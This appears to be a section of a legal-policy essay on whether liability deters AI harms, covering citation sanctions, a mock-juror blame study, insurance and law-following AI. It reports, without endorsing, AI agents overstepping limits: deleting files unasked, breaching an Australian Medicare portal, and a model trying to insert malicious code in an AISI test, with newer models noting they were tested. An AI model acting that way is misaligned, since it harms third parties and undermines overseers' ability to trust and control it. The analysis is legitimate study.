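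Weil thinks this matters especially for frontier AI. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, he argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A court applying negligence then cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be negligent, because a person can be negligent in doing something that nobody could do without unreasonable risk. He accepts that courts sometimes dismiss such claims out of respect for social norms, but thinks the norms that excuse a scenic drive do not excuse releasing a dangerous AI system. The Georgia judge in *Walters*, however, refused to treat releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes as negligence in itself.

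### The share of victims who can prove their case

Even where the law entitles victims to compensation, its effect on a developer depends on how many of them win. Suppose a flaw injures someone once in 10 million uses, and people use the model a billion times. The 100 resulting injuries, at $100,000 each, cost $10 million, and repairing the flaw would cost $2 million. A developer that expects to pay for every injury will make the repair. If only a tenth of the victims can prove their case, it expects to pay $1 million, so leaving the flaw alone is cheaper.

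The developer makes the repair when

q × H > C

where q is the share of the harm it expects to pay for, H is the total harm and C is the cost of the repair. Here it needs q to be above 20 per cent. A change in the rules of proof that raised q from 10 to 25 per cent would therefore lead to the repair, although no victim would receive a larger award. This is the main practical argument for a malfunction doctrine or for the presumptions in the European directive. A court could also multiply each award by ten, but the other 90 victims would still receive nothing.

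The formula also predicts which flaws a developer will repair. Suppose one flaw makes a home agent turn on stoves at night. It does $3 million of damage, and 80 per cent of the victims win their lawsuits because the malfunction is obvious. Another flaw makes a medical program give plausible but wrong advice. It does $10 million of damage, but only 10 per cent of the victims win compensation, since most never learn that the advice was wrong. The developer expects to pay $2.4 million for the stoves and $1 million for the advice. If each repair costs $2 million, the developer will repair the stove flaw, which does less harm, and leave the other.

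Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies that found the reputational damage from lawsuits deterred companies more than the payments did. The chatbot cases are consistent with this. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after the Raine family sued in August 2025. That October, while Megan Garcia's case was pending, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended conversations between its characters and users under 18. Neither company had lost a case at the time. But both also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators in those months, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed.

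### Fines for invented citations

For more than three years, courts have publicly punished lawyers who file invented citations, which provides a longer test of whether liability changes behavior. Conditions strongly favor deterrence because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, the opposing side has a strong incentive to check too, and the judge knows who signed the document.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about a brief that cited six nonexistent opinions, Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known database of such decisions, reports that Castel also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. The lawyers had made things worse by standing by the cases when challenged and filing supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also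 written.

The fine was widely reported, but many more cases followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who tracks AI hallucinations in legal filings, had recorded 1,455 cases worldwide by mid-May 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in his database that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

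In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) concludes that American federal courts' sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. He found individual fines of between $250 and $7,500, and points out that lawyers have a financial incentive not to check their filings. Suppose checking a filing takes two hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. If one unchecked filing in a hundred leads to a $3,000 fine, skipping the check saves $600 and costs $30 in expected fines. Many offenders pay nothing, and by Vaquill's count only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 27 per cent, list a payment.

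Some courts have become much harsher. A New York federal judge had already ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, and in October 2026 ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). If the chance of being caught is 1 in 100, the expected penalty is still only about $390 per unchecked filing, so losing a licence or a client probably matters more than any fine. In June a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and in November So (2026) reported an outright ban in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

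### What the count can show

A rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions have failed, because lawyers use AI far more than they used to. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year, and courts find invented citations in 1 per cent of them, or 100 documents. If lawyers file 100,000 the next year and the rate falls to 0.3 per cent, the number of cases still rises to 300.

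Lawyers' use of AI has grown. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees had used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the number found even if lawyers make no more mistakes.

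The count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers only the first 54 days of a 92-day quarter, and decisions can take time to reach the database. Even so, the count fell by 19 per cent from the first quarter to the third, while AI use was presumably still growing.

Charlotin attributes that mostly to better models and tools rather than to deterrence. The evidence for his explanation is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested successive OpenAI models and found that 6.57 per cent of GPT-5.1's legal citations were hallucinations, a higher rate than an earlier model's. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) likewise notes that the rate did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models. However, GPT-5.1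 came out in November 2025, and lawyers have since had better models to choose from.

Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 885 such entries, compared with 587 involving lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people without a lawyer cannot use commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case. A penalty cannot deter people who do not know about that risk. A free tool that checks citations would probably help this group more than a larger fine.

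To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many filings used AI, including those that nobody challenged. They could then compare courts that punish heavily with courts that mostly give warnings. Until someone does this, Rodriguez's conclusion remains plausible but unproven, even for a mistake that is easy to understand and prevent.

### How jurors divide the blame

A lawyer who signs a brief is an obvious person to hold responsible. When an AI agent causes harm, jurors may want to blame the agent, but it cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets the agent's share of the blame instead.

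Researchers recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors and gave each participant two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's files without asking, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

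In the first round, 36 per cent of participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted files to the AI and none to its maker. People who saw more humanlike qualities in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

Three participants started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript. They assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

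| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more, company less | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the loss is $100,000 and each party owes only its own share, the company pays $55,000 under the first answer and $30,000 under the last. Courts in most American states deduct the victim's own share, so the victim can recover $90,000 under the first answer and $75,000 under the last.

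In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), participants later moved some of its fault to the victim, the user or both. Many of them may simply have scaled up the remaining shares to reach 100 per cent. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). If real jurors do the same, companies will pay less than they would if they were liable for their AI as they are for an employee.

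In a third round, the researchers explained how the law would turn the percentages into money and showed the amounts on a live calculator. For example, under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything owed from any one defendant at fault. Jurors could have changed their percentages to help the victim get paid, but they crossed the thresholds that mattered in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned only about rules without such thresholds.

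Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest applying joint and several liability to companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even when jurors had put most of the blame on a user with no money. This rule would not help when the blame had shifted only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

The participants answered alone, heard no lawyers and did not discuss the cases with other jurors. All of them were first given the option of blaming the AI, which never happens in a real trial. A group without that option would show more clearly whether the AI's involvement costs victims money.

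### Blaming the person who was watching

Holding a user liable does some good if the user could have prevented the harm, but it can do harm if they could not. In Selbst's hospital example, doctors misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients on their own and 50 with an AI program. Suppose 40 of the 100 misdiagnoses made without the program are careless, and each successful claim costs $200,000. Doctors working alone would pay $8 million. If courts made them pay for all 50 of the program's errors, including those no doctor could detect, they would pay $10 million. They could save $2 million by giving up the program, but 50 more patients would be misdiagnosed.

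Companies can also appoint a person to approve an AI agent's actions without giving that person a real chance to catch mistakes. Someone who must approve 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each. Making this person liable will not give them more time, and it may shield the manager who set the pace. Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone". In the mock-juror study, jurors shifted some of the AI's fault to users in 48 of the 97 answers.

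Courts can take account of what an overseer was able to do. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. He could have caught them if his colleagues had given him more time. Selbst's doctor could not have caught the program's error even with unlimited time, so a court should ask whether somebody else could have improved the program or warned her about it.

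### Insurance

Most defendants do not pay damages themselves, because they have insurance. In a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued for strict liability partly because a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Insured companies can still have an incentive to take care if careful companies pay lower premiums. Car insurers can base premiums on drivers' accident records, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI model released last month.

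Flaws shared by many users of the same AI are a larger problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 clinics each pay $1,500 a year for insurance, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million claim that year. The insurer collects $15 million and expects to pay $10 million. If the clinics' mistakes are independent, it will rarely pay much more than $10 million. If all the clinics use the same model and an update makes it recommend a dangerous drug, every clinic could face a claim, and the insurer might owe $10 billion.

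Insurers have begun to exclude such risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from their policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

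An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy developer more careful, because the developer has to pay for its own mistakes. A small clinic may go bankrupt, leaving its patients without compensation. That risk might lead the clinic to avoid AI, but the exclusion would not deter its managers if they never read it.

### Harm that the developer could not pay for

A company cannot lose more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among three safety programmes that differ in cost and in how much they reduce the risk. The last two columns of the table add each programme's cost to the expected loss, first for the developer under strict liability and then for everyone.

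| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to developer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for the public, but the basic one costs the developer least. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer a better incentive, and this holds for the advanced programme. If a court would accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic one. The argument fails for the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million even if it removes all liability. On these figures,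 a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme over the comprehensive one and risk being held liable.

Liability can make a company more reckless after a disaster. If the company expects to lose everything in court, it has nothing more to lose by gambling on a risky new product that might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race even faster to build more powerful systems.

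### The incentive not to look

The example with 100 injuries also helps explain why Ramakrishnan thinks liability discourages developers from looking for harm and disclosing it. Suppose only ten victims can prove their case, but the developer could publish records that would allow 60 to do so. Publishing them would cost it another $5 million in damages. It would do better financially not to publish the records, and better still not to collect them.

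Strict liability does not remove this problem, because proof that the model caused the injury may then be almost all a victim needs.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay fits Ramakrishnan's argument, but it does not show that anyone kept quiet for fear of being sued. A company may also take weeks to notice what an agent has done or to work out whose system it entered. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, as Fortune reported that month, so the prospect of lawsuits does not stop all disclosure.

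Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or has not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. In the example, extra damages of $600,000 for each of the ten victims who could win even without the hidden records would cost the developer $6 million, which is more than it saves by hiding them. But the developer would face this penalty only if somebody found out what it had hidden. Ramakrishnan doubts that such measures would be enough without regulation.

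Courts already reward candour from lawyers. In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for false citations and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill found similar remarks in other decisions. An injured person's compensation is harder to reduce in return for a developer's candour, because the victim has lost just as much whether or not the developer admitted the failure.

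### Training models to follow the law

If the threat of damages does not reliably change what developers do, another option is to design AI models to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents, especially those used in high-stakes settings such as government, to refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. Such an agent could help its user with anything lawful but would not commit fraud or hack a rival's computers.

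Such an agent would be the opposite of Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only because he dislikes the consequences of breaking it. It would not need to fear punishment or have legal personality. A court could also use Ramakrishnan's first test for a malfunction to apply much the same standard afterwards.

The proposal suits deliberate misconduct better than mistakes. An agent trained to obey the law might refuse to invent identities and deceive a software maintainer. It might still turn on a stove after misreading a calendar, because it would not recognise that it was doing anything wrong. Much of accident law also has no list of forbidden acts, so an agent that tried to obey negligence law would have to judge what a reasonable person would do.

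The proposal depends on whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that it sometimes does. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. This suggests that a developer should teach the reasons for a law along with examples of obeying it, and should not rely on a test that resembles the training.

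A model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, examined the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real project. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes their improvement harder to interpret. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
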